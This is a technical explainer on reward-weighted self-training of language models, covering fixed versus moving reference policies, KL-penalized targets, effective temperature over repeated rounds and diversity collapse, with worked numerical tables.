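# Fixed and moving reference policies in reward-weighted self-training

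## Background: training a model on its own reward-weighted answers

Reward-weighted self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it has generated. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The approach suits mathematics and programming in particular, because a short program can compare a final answer with the known result or run code against tests, so nobody needs to write worked solutions by hand.

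One cycle of this kind, called a round, has four steps. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the current model first generates, say, ten answers. A checker then gives 1 to each answer that ends in 408 and 0 to the rest. In the weighting step, the trainer either discards the answers that scored 0 (filtering) or keeps all the answers and gives the better ones more weight. In the fitting step, the network learns to imitate the weighted answers by next-word prediction, as in its original training. The resulting model generates the answers for the next round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a loop like this on competition mathematics and programming problems. They point out that the model generating the answers stays fixed within a round and changes between rounds.

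### Terms

A *policy* is a model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *base policy*, written π₀, is the policy before any reward-weighted training. Suppose π₀ gives only two answers to the multiplication prompt, 408 with probability 0.2 and 398 with probability 0.8. A *reference policy* is the policy that a training round reweights, or the one that a penalty measures distance from. It can be the base policy or a later one.

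The *reward* r is the number that a verifier, a person or a reward model (a second network that predicts human judgements) gives an answer. Here the right answer, 408, gets 1 and the wrong answer, 398, gets 0. Many methods turn rewards into weights with the formula exp(r/β), where β is the *temperature*. At β = 0.72 the right answer gets about four times the weight of the wrong one, and at half that temperature about sixteen times. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal. Researchers can choose β by hand or compute it. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) compute it from a limit on how far the reweighted distribution may move from the last policy. β is different from a language model's decoding temperature, which sets how random the generated text is and acts before there is any reward.

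*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all answers y, and the result is zero only when p and q are equal. The divergence from an even split (0.5, 0.5) to the base policy (0.2, 0.8) is about 0.22, and in the other direction it is about 0.19, so the order matters. Fitting a model to data minimizes KL(data ‖ model), while the penalties common in reinforcement learning use KL(model ‖ reference).

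A *prior* is a distribution before some piece of evidence is taken into account, and a *posterior* is the distribution afterward. The posterior is the prior times the probability of the evidence under each possibility, normalized to sum to one. If 408 has a prior of 0.2, 398 has a prior of 0.8, and the evidence is four times as probable under 408, then both have a posterior of 0.5, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

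### The expectation-maximization reading

That last calculation is one round of reward-weighted training, with the reward used as the evidence. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Geoffrey Hinton described a "relative payoff procedure" for simple reward learning. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped this procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a method statisticians use to fit models with unobserved parts. The mapping let them prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure increases the average reward even when it changes the parameters by large amounts.

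The argument runs as follows in the version that Singh and colleagues give for language models. Imagine that each answer either counts as a success or does not, with a probability proportional to some weight w(y) that never falls as the reward rises. The aim is to make success as probable as possible, which means raising log Σ π(y)w(y), where π is the current policy. For any distribution q over answers, this quantity splits exactly into two parts:

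log Σ π(y)w(y) = [ average of log w under q − KL(q ‖ π) ] + KL(q ‖ q\*)

Here q\* is the normalized product of the policy and the weight. It is the posterior over answers given a success, with the current policy as the prior. Since KL divergence is never negative, the bracketed expression is a lower bound on the quantity of interest.

The E-step ("expectation") is the reweighting step in the loop. It sets q equal to q\*, which makes the last term zero, so the bound equals the true value. The M-step ("maximization") is the fitting step. It keeps q fixed and changes the policy to reduce KL(q ‖ π), which raises the bound. Since the true value is at least as high as the bound, the probability of success cannot have gone down. In the running example, with weights of 4 and 1, the average weight under the base policy is 1.6. The reweighted distribution gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so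 the average weight after a perfect fit is 2.5.

Xu (2025), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applies the same interpretation to models that write out their reasoning, and notes that any fit that raises the bound is enough for the M-step. The guarantee also requires an exact E-step, which is never achieved in practice because training uses a finite sample of answers rather than the whole distribution.

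When the weight is a positive reward, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, link the gain to the spread of the rewards. With one prompt and one reward per answer, their result implies that one exact round raises the average reward by the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. If all the answers the policy can give earn the same reward, the round changes nothing.

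The guarantee covers only success and does not limit how far the policy can move from the base policy. Each E-step uses the current model as its prior, so after the first round the base policy no longer appears in the formula and has an effect only through the model that round produced.

### What a weighted fit learns

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the EM approach to robot arms. In their general formula, the weight on each action is the policy's probability for that action times a transformed reward. When they turn to actual samples, they use only the transformed reward as the weight. Actions with a high probability under the policy already appear more often among the samples, so multiplying by the probability would count it twice. The training code therefore computes each example's weight from its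 reward alone, with no explicit term for the sampling policy.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state the general rule behind this. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that a checking program can supply.) Let q now be the sampler, meaning whatever distribution produced the training answers, and let w be the weight on each answer. The fitting step minimizes the weighted loss

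L = − Σ q(y) w(y) log π(y)

over the policies π that the network can represent. Write W for the average weight, Σ q(y)w(y), and define a new distribution p(y) = q(y)w(y)/W. Substituting p into the loss gives

L = W × [ H(p) + KL(p ‖ π) ]

where H(p) is the entropy of p, a number that does not depend on π. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering KL(p ‖ π), and the minimum lies at π = p. A weighted fit learns *the sampler times the weight*, normalized. Štrupl and colleagues reach the same form for their setting by a direct argument, with the old policy as the sampler and the expected return as the weight.

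The rule assumes unlimited samples and a network flexible enough to represent p. An answer that the sampler never produces has a product of zero whatever its reward, so no weighting can teach it. The fitting step's starting parameters do not appear in the formula, so they don't change the target, though they may well affect how close an imperfect fit comes to it. If the trainer generates answers at a raised decoding temperature, as Xu does to get more variety, the sampler is a flattened version of the policy, and the target is that flattened distribution times the weight.

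The factor W differs between prompts and determines how much each prompt counts. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare two methods for pass/fail rewards. For any single prompt, REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning method, and the newer MaxRL both target the current policy restricted to its correct answers. REINFORCE weights each prompt by its pass rate, while MaxRL removes that factor. Under REINFORCE, a prompt that the model solves 90 percent of the time therefore counts nine times as much as an equally common one that it solves 10 percent of the time.

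The choice of weight changes the target too. Shu and colleagues consider a policy split evenly between a right answer with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. If the weight is the raw reward, the fitted policy puts all its probability on the right answer. If the weight is exp(r/β) with β = 1, the right answer gets only 73 percent, because the wrong answer still has a weight of 1. They also compared the two weights on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, using the same sampler for both. Exponential weights reached 90.7 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 89.2 percent for raw rewards, and 62.0 against 58.4 percent on the harder MATH set. These are single runs, and accuracy is only an indirect sign of which distribution a model has learned, so the algebra is stronger evidence than the experiment that the weight changes the target.

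### The same weight with a different sampler

In the next example, the weights stay at 4 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, but the sampler changes. Samples come from the base policy in the first block of the table and from the policy resulting from that training in the second. The resulting policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

| Sampler | Answer | Probability under the sampler | Weight | Product | Probability after a perfect fit |
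|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 408 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Base policy | 398 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Policy after one round | 408 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Policy after one round | 398 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Policy after one round, with correction | 408 | 0.5 | 4 × 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Policy after one round, with correction | 398 | 0.5 | 1 × 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The reward, the temperature and the loss function are the same in the first two blocks, and yet one fit ends at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The third block undoes the difference by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the base policy's probability to the sampler's: 0.2/0.5 for the right answer and 0.8/0.5 for the wrong one. Statisticians know this as importance weighting. Shu and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights will do, apart from multiplying all the weights for a prompt by a constant. To aim at the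 base policy times exp(r/β) with samples from some other policy q, the weight has to be

w(y) = [π₀(y) / q(y)] × exp(r(y)/β)

Leave out the ratio and the fit aims at q times exp(r/β) instead.

Filtering works the same way, but this is harder to notice because every surviving answer has the same weight. Suppose that 30 percent of one sampler's answers reach 408 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, and another 10 percent by long multiplication, while a second sampler has these proportions reversed. Both samplers have a pass rate of 40 percent and the same filter. A model that fits the first sampler's surviving answers will split the number three times out of four, while a model that fits the second's will do so one time in four. Song and colleagues state the general result that, with a pass/fail reward, training on another generator's samples fits that generator's distribution of successes.

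Some loops omit the correction, even though it is a single ratio, because that ratio can become extreme for long answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), so the ratio is also a product over tokens. If two policies differ by only 1 percent at each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a thousand-token answer differ by a factor of about 21,000. A few answers with enormous ratios can then outweigh all the others. Xu raises this problem for long reasoning and leaves such ratios out; after each fitting step, the updated model generates the samples for the next round.

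A ratio in the training code doesn't necessarily correct back to the base policy. In the widely used reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, as Xu describes it, the ratio compares the policy in training with the slightly older policy that generated the samples, so it corrects towards the newest policy. A trainer who wants to keep the base policy as the reference can keep drawing samples from it or add a penalty for moving away from it, and each option has its own drawbacks.

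An exact correction for the change in the sampler keeps the target the same however many rounds there are. Without any correction, the new sampler becomes the prior for the next round, and each round's reweighting is applied on top of the earlier ones. So for any loop that runs more than once, one has to check whether it corrects for the change in the sampler.

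## The fixed-reference target and what it keeps of the base model

Many trainers keep the base policy as the reference throughout by adding a penalty for moving away from it. The model then learns to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training. The first term is its average reward. The second charges β units of reward for each unit of KL divergence from the base policy, so a smaller β makes departures cheaper. This objective has an exact solution, the fixed-reference target, which depends only on the base policy, the reward and β.

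### Deriving the target

Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). These products do not generally sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Zπ\*(y) in place of the product, and moving the constant out of the sum, leaves

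J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. Since a KL divergence is never negative, J can't exceed β log Z, and only π\* reaches that value. Any other policy falls short by β times its KL divergence from π\*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the identity in the same way in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits the solution itself to papers from 2010, 2017 and 2018, the last by Abdolmaleki and colleagues.

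The derivation assumes that the network can represent π\*. If it can't, training at best finds the representable policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π\*). Fitting the network to samples from the base policy, weighted by exp(r/β), has the same target but minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π\* ‖ π), so the two methods may produce different policies when the network can't represent π\*.

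### A running example

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers and β = 1.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Weight exp(r/β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.346 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.470 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| D | 0.01 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.074 | 0.043 |

The products sum to Z = 1.734, so the highest possible value of J is log 1.734, or about 0.55. The next table checks the identity on four policies. Because β is 1, the shortfall in the last column is also each policy's KL divergence from the target.

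| Policy | Average reward | KL from base | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Target | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| Always D | 2.00 | 4.61 | −2.61 | 3.16 |

The policy that always gives the best answer, D, has the highest average reward but the lowest J. The base policy gives D only one time in a hundred, so the penalty for always giving it is log 100, or 4.61.

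### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as a posterior. The base policy is the prior over answers, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood, meaning the probability that a given answer counts as optimal. A probability can't exceed 1, so their derivation needs rewards of zero or less. This isn't a real restriction, because subtracting the same number from every reward changes Z but not π\*.

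In the running example, subtracting 2 gives likelihoods of 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and C, and 1 for D. Suppose we draw 1,000 answers from the base policy and keep each one with a probability equal to its likelihood. On average, we keep about 81 of the 600 A's, 110 of the 300 B's, 33 of the 90 C's and all 10 D's. The kept answers have the target's proportions. For example, A makes up 81 of roughly 235, or 34.6 percent.

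The identity for J is also the expectation-maximization identity from the background section, with log w = r/β, but here the base policy stays the prior throughout training.

Korbak and colleagues support this reading partly by arguing that, without the penalty, a policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect and the training explores every answer. They also cite a method that gets comparable results by fitting a target distribution, though it isn't equivalent to reward maximization. They conclude that matching a distribution accounts for the success of KL-penalized training. Their framing is useful when a trained model disappoints, because it separates a badly chosen target from a failure to reach a good one. They concede that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't yet explain why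 average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments.

Alignment researchers raised several objections to the argument online. One was that a model should often give the single best-looking answer, so a policy without randomness is no failure. On this view, anyone who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly, since closeness to web text is a poor proxy for it. The penalty would still help maintain exploration and slow the policy enough for the reward model to keep up. Another researcher expected any method that limits the policy's movement to work while optimization stays light. He wrote that, with careful tuning, PPO can do without the penalty because it already limits each update. However, PPO limits the distance from a recent policy, so removing the penalty also removes the fixed target. A third objection concerned models that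 query a search engine or talk with a person during training, whose results depend on the environment's replies as well as the model's text.

A defender answered the first objection by doubting that feedback will ever be good enough to reward truth on hard questions. If it isn't, staying close to existing data protects against optimizing a faulty reward. He also wanted the trained model to remain a conditional version of the original predictor, which is what the survivors in the sampling example are. Korbak thought the dispute depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. These objections concern whether π\* is worth aiming at, not the algebra, and the first matters wherever one good answer is enough.

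### What the target keeps

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and they keep their base odds, whatever β is. B is three and a third times as likely as C under both the base policy and the target, although both have gained probability. The same is true when the reward misses a difference between answers, so a helpful answer and one that only feigns helpfulness keep their base odds if they earn the same reward. Adding a bonus for randomness changes these odds. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then contains the base probabilities raised to a power below one. If the bonus has the same weight as the KL penalty, that power is one half, and B is only 1.8 times as likely as C.

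The target also limits how much any answer's probability can change. Each probability is multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β), so Z lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β). No answer's probability can therefore grow or shrink by more than a factor of exp((r_max − r_min)/β). In the example, this limit is e², about 7.4, while D grows by a factor of 4.3 and A shrinks by a factor of 1.7. The limit also applies to groups of answers, so with the same rewards and β, a behaviour that the base policy produces once in a million answers could appear at most about seven times in a million.

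As with any weighted fit, an answer that the base model gives zero probability stays at zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make the same point in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* about a method that exponentially reweights a frozen reference. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the problem is answers too rare to appear in the samples.

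More training does not move the target, because neither the number of steps nor the current policy appears in its formula. At the target, r(y) − β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] equals β log Z for every answer. For D this is 2 − log 4.26, and for A it is 0 + log 1.73, both about 0.55. Shifting a little probability from one answer to another therefore does not improve the objective, and longer training can only bring the policy closer to the target. The target moves if the trainer changes β or the reference midway, or retrains the reward model.

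A policy can come close to the maximum of J without having these properties of π\*. Suppose a policy never gives D, the best answer, and divides the remaining probability among A, B and C in the target's proportions. Its J falls short of the maximum by −log(1 − 0.043), about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the base policy.

### How sharp the target can be

At β = 1 the target looks mild, since the worst answer still has a third of the probability. At β = 0.1, D gets 99.8 percent. The growth limit is then e²⁰, about 485 million, which has no effect because D's probability can grow at most a hundredfold before it reaches 1. B and C still have the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, but together they have less than 0.2 percent of the probability.

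According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two answers become equally likely when the temperature β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log base probabilities. For D and B this is 1/log 30, or about 0.29, and below that D is the most likely answer of the four. In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts a switch to the rarer answer at β ≈ 0.132, and the optimized policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that temperature, an answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same base probability and a reward 0.1 lower.

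*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that if the reference gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, and infers that the policy can't collapse onto one or a few answers. The proof is sound, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also nonzero, and an answer that unlikely will never be sampled in practice. A fixed reference restrains the model only to the extent that β is large relative to the differences in reward.

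### Does the fixed target cause low diversity?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that KL-penalized training often loses diversity because it optimizes its objective correctly. When rewards differ and β is small, the target puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answers, as in the example at β = 0.1. If several answers have equal rewards, as when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer, the target keeps the base policy's odds between them. If the base policy gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another, so does the target, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

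The word "collapse" fits the first part better than the second. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, so a target fails their test whenever the base policy was lopsided. With equal rewards, the target has exactly the base policy's diversity among correct answers. This means that training won't broaden a narrow base model, but it gives no reason for a broad one to become narrow.

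Their simplest language-model experiment goes beyond what the algebra predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, rewarded both numbers equally, and varied β and the random seed. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, and most settled on 1, which the base policy favours. Any run that settled on 2 departed from the target, which never reverses the base odds between equal-reward answers. For the runs that settled on 1, the paper doesn't report the base odds, so it's unclear how much of the imbalance the target would also have.

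The value-gap identity may explain why the penalty was so weak here. A policy that gives only one answer falls short of the maximum by β log(1/p), where p is that answer's probability under the target. If the target is split evenly between two answers and β = 0.03, one of the settings in the experiment, the shortfall is about 0.02 on a task where success earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.001 it is 0.0007. Noise in training could easily outweigh a penalty that small.

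Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) explicitly draw this distinction between the optimum and the optimization in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. In their toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions whenever β was above zero. They attribute the narrowing seen in reinforcement learning to the optimization, since the ideal optimum preserves the ratios among correct answers. The toy problem is far easier to optimize than a language model, so their result shows only that a fixed reference doesn't make collapse inevitable.

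*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure toward collapse to the average-reward term, with the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study why trained models often do worse than before when they get several attempts at a problem, and they criticize the field's focus on KL(π ‖ π₀). GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the penalty to KL(π₀ ‖ π) changes the optimum to βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal reward still keep their base odds, so swapping the two penalties can change the path of training but not how the optimum divides probability among correct answers.

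The evidence from ordinary chat prompts is weaker than the paper's title implies. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on such prompts with a reward model and counted the distinct ideas in ten answers per question. The base model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96 and RLOO, a related algorithm, 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while diversity in wording rose.

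Their remedy keeps the base policy as the reference and changes the reward. Among answers above a quality threshold, they pick the one that the base policy gives most often and raise the rewards of the others until all of them are equally likely under the target. In the running example, adding β log(0.30/0.09), or 1.20, to C's reward would make it as likely as B. With this change, many runs of the number experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often. This is close to what Korbak's critics had asked for, since the reward now includes the preference for variety.

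## Using each new policy as the next prior

Many self-training loops sample from the newest model and omit the ratio that would reweight those samples to match the base policy, so each round's policy becomes the prior for the next (moving-prior iteration). After k exact rounds with the weight exp(r/β), the policy is proportional to the base policy times exp(k·r/β), which is the fixed-reference target at temperature β/k.

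### Proof by induction

Let π_k be the policy after k rounds, and suppose every round is exact, with unlimited samples and a network that fits the reweighted distribution perfectly. Each round then gives

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_k

where Z_k is the average of exp(r/β) under π_k. The claim is that

π_k(y) = π₀(y) exp(k·r(y)/β) / C_k

where C_k is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. At k = 0 the exponential is 1, and the formula gives the base policy. If the formula holds after k rounds, putting it into the update gives

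π_{k+1}(y) = π₀(y) exp((k+1)·r(y)/β) / (C_k Z_k)

This is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. The probabilities sum to one, so C_k Z_k must equal C_{k+1}, and the claim holds for every k. In the running example with β = 1, the first two rounds have Z₀ = 1.73 and Z₁ = 2.32. Their product, 4.03, is the normalizer for a single round with weight exp(2r).

The factor exp(k·r/β) matches the fixed-reference formula with β replaced by β/k, so running k rounds at temperature β gives the same policy as one round at β/k. The policy π_k therefore maximizes the average reward minus β/k times the KL divergence from the base policy, even though the penalty in each round has coefficient β. Each round adds 1/β to the reward exponent c.

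If the temperature changes between rounds, the exponent c is the sum 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + … + 1/β_k. If the temperature doubles every round, c stays below 2/β₁ no matter how many rounds are run, whereas at a constant temperature it grows without bound.

After k rounds, any answer's probability can change by a factor of at most exp(k(r_max − r_min)/β). In the running example, this limit is about 7.4 for one round. After seven rounds it is 1.2 million, which is too large to guarantee that even a one-in-a-million behaviour stays rare.

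### The running example over ten rounds

The table continues the four-answer example, in which A has reward 0, B and C have reward 1, D has reward 2, and β = 1. The last two columns give each policy's KL divergence from the base policy and from the previous round's policy.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from base | KL from previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 0.00 | – |
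| 1 | 0.346 | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.483 | 0.145 | 0.324 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.317 | 0.095 | 0.577 | 1.56 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 0.790 | 1.79 | 3.31 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 2.00 | 4.59 | 0.00 |

The loop appears to favour B after two rounds, but by round five B has lost most of its probability to D. The reward, temperature and code stay the same throughout.

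The changeover point follows from the odds. After k rounds, the odds of D against B are (0.01/0.30) × exp(k(2 − 1)/β). Setting them to 1 and solving for k gives

k = β ln(0.30/0.01) / (2 − 1) ≈ 3.4

So B is still ahead after three rounds, and D leads after four. The lead changes at an effective temperature of 1/3.4, or about 0.29, the same value that GX-Chen and colleagues' formula gave for a fixed reference.

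The number of rounds D needs to overtake B grows only with the logarithm of D's rarity. If the base policy gave D once in 100,000 answers instead of once in 100, D would overtake B after 10.3 rounds, so making D a thousand times rarer delays it by only seven rounds. But halving the reward gap doubles the number of rounds. This arithmetic assumes exact distributions. A loop that draws a few hundred answers per prompt would probably not sample such a rare D in its first round.

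### How the average reward rises and where it ends

Treating c as a continuous quantity makes the whole path easier to see. Write π_c for the base policy times exp(c·r), normalized, and r̄ for its average reward. Differentiating the formula gives

dπ_c(y)/dc = π_c(y) [r(y) − r̄]

An answer gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses probability when its reward is below it. B's probability therefore rises until the average reward passes B's reward of 1, at c ≈ 2.05, and then falls. The highest-reward answers are never below the average, so under exact updates their probability can't fall.

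Multiplying both sides by r(y) and summing over the answers gives the rate for the average reward:

dr̄/dc = Σ π_c(y) r(y) [r(y) − r̄] = Var(r)

The average reward thus rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. Shu and colleagues derive the same identity. In the example, the variance stays between 0.26 and 0.30 until c = 4, so the average reward rises by about 0.29 in each of the first four rounds. It rises by 0.22 in the fifth and then levels off as the policy concentrates on D. A flat reward curve means that the answers the policy still produces earn nearly equal rewards. This happens when the policy almost always produces the best answer, but also when it almost never produces answers better than its usual ones.

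Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula by exp(c·r_max) shows where the path ends. Each answer's term becomes π₀(y) exp(−c[r_max − r(y)]). As c grows, this term shrinks to zero for any answer below the maximum reward and stays at π₀(y) for the best answers. The limit is therefore the base policy restricted to its highest-reward answers. Without D, B and C would tie for the highest reward, and the loop would end with B at 0.77 and C at 0.23, the same ratio as in the base policy and in every row of the table.

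If the checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, the loop ends at the base policy's distribution over correct answers. As with a fixed reference, any loss of diversity among equally rewarded answers must come from something other than the reward weighting, such as sampling noise or imperfect fitting.

The policy concentrates on the best answers faster when the gap γ between the best reward and the next best is larger. Shu and colleagues show that after k rounds, the total probability of all other answers is at most [(1 − p)/p] × exp(−kγ/β), where p is the base probability of the best answers. In the example, the bound is 0.67 after five rounds and 0.0045 after ten, while the actual probabilities are 0.21 and 0.0018.

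If many answers have almost the highest reward, γ is tiny and this bound is weak. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives another bound that doesn't depend on γ. For a single prompt, the average reward is at most β log(1/p)/k below the maximum.

A short argument gives the same bound. The normalizer for exponent c is at least p·exp(c·r_max), because the best answers alone contribute that much. Its logarithm is also the area under the average-reward curve from 0 to c, so the total shortfall along the path is at most log(1/p). Since the shortfall only decreases, its final value is at most log(1/p)/c, where c = k/β.

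### Mirror descent and curated images

Researchers in several fields have arrived at this iteration, which optimization theorists call mirror descent. Each step improves the objective, with a penalty for distance from the current point. When KL divergence measures the distance, the step multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β). *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) uses this idea to organize several older reinforcement learning algorithms. It shows that the exact version of TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, is this form of mirror descent and therefore converges to an optimal policy.

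They study tasks with many decisions in a row, so their exponent contains an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice, counting later consequences. If a model answers a prompt in a single step, the advantage is the reward minus a constant for that prompt. The constant cancels, leaving the formula above.

Neu and colleagues also mention Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), who treated control problems as probabilistic inference. Their work is associated with the name "posterior policy iteration", which fits because each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior.

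For language models, Shu and colleagues prove the k-round formula by the induction above and call β/k the effective temperature. Huang and colleagues also prove it and add that the set of answers with nonzero probability stays the same in every round, so answers drop out only in the limit.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) reached the result without any reward in the training code. They studied image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. Some public datasets contain these chosen pictures, so later models train on them.

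Ferbach and colleagues model this process with a generator that produces K candidates, a user who picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and a next generator that learns to imitate the picks. As K grows, the next generator's distribution approaches the current one times exp(r), normalized. In this limit, repeating the process t times gives the starting distribution times exp(t·r), again normalized. They point out that this is the optimum of KL-penalized reward maximization with β = 1/t, and call the connection surprising because the training only imitates pictures.

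The identity β = 1/t holds only in the limit of many candidates. With K candidates, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one round. If users chose among four answers drawn from the running example, D would rise from 0.010 to 0.024 in the first round, compared with 0.043 under the exponential weight. The growth factor still depends only on an answer's reward, so answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds for any K. With at least two candidates, the process also converges to the same limit, though more slowly when K is small, provided the starting model gives the highest-reward answers a nonzero probability.

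### The same evidence, counted k times

Statisticians use this calculation deliberately and call it data cloning. For a parameter θ and a dataset, the likelihood L(θ) is the probability of the data for each value of θ, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes L(θ) largest. Finding this maximum directly can be hard in complicated models, but sampling from a posterior is often feasible.

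*An ANOVA Test for Parameter Estimability using Data Cloning* (2013) explains data cloning with a thought experiment in which K people independently repeat the study and all happen to get exactly the same data. The posterior is then proportional to the prior times L(θ)^K. For large K, under regularity conditions, it becomes a narrow bell curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Lele and co-authors named the method in 2007, but *Approximate maximum likelihood estimation using data-cloning ABC* (2015) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Robert.

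For example, suppose the prior for a coin is equivalent to having seen ten heads and ten tails, and ten real tosses give seven heads. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 0.7.

| Copies of the data | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.014 |

With one copy, the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5. With a hundred copies, the prior has almost no effect, and the posterior is as narrow as it would be after a thousand tosses.

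In moving-prior iteration, the base policy acts as a Bayesian prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and each round multiplies by the same likelihood again. In the limit, answers tied for the highest reward keep their relative odds from the base policy, just as parameter values tied for the highest likelihood keep their prior odds however many times the update is repeated.

Statisticians know that the extra copies contain no new information, so they multiply the posterior variance by K to recover the uncertainty of the original data. In the coin example this gives 100 × 0.000207, or about 0.021, which matches the variance of an estimate from ten tosses. A self-training loop makes no such correction. On the Bayesian reading, the reward is evidence that a posterior should use once. After k rounds the policy has used the same evidence k times, so its growing confidence comes from repetition rather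 than from new information.

### Weighting by the raw reward

Some loops use the reward itself as the weight. Each round multiplies the policy by r and renormalizes, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y)·r(y)^k. Since r^k = exp(k log r), this is the earlier formula with log r in place of r/β, and its path and limit follow from the same arguments.

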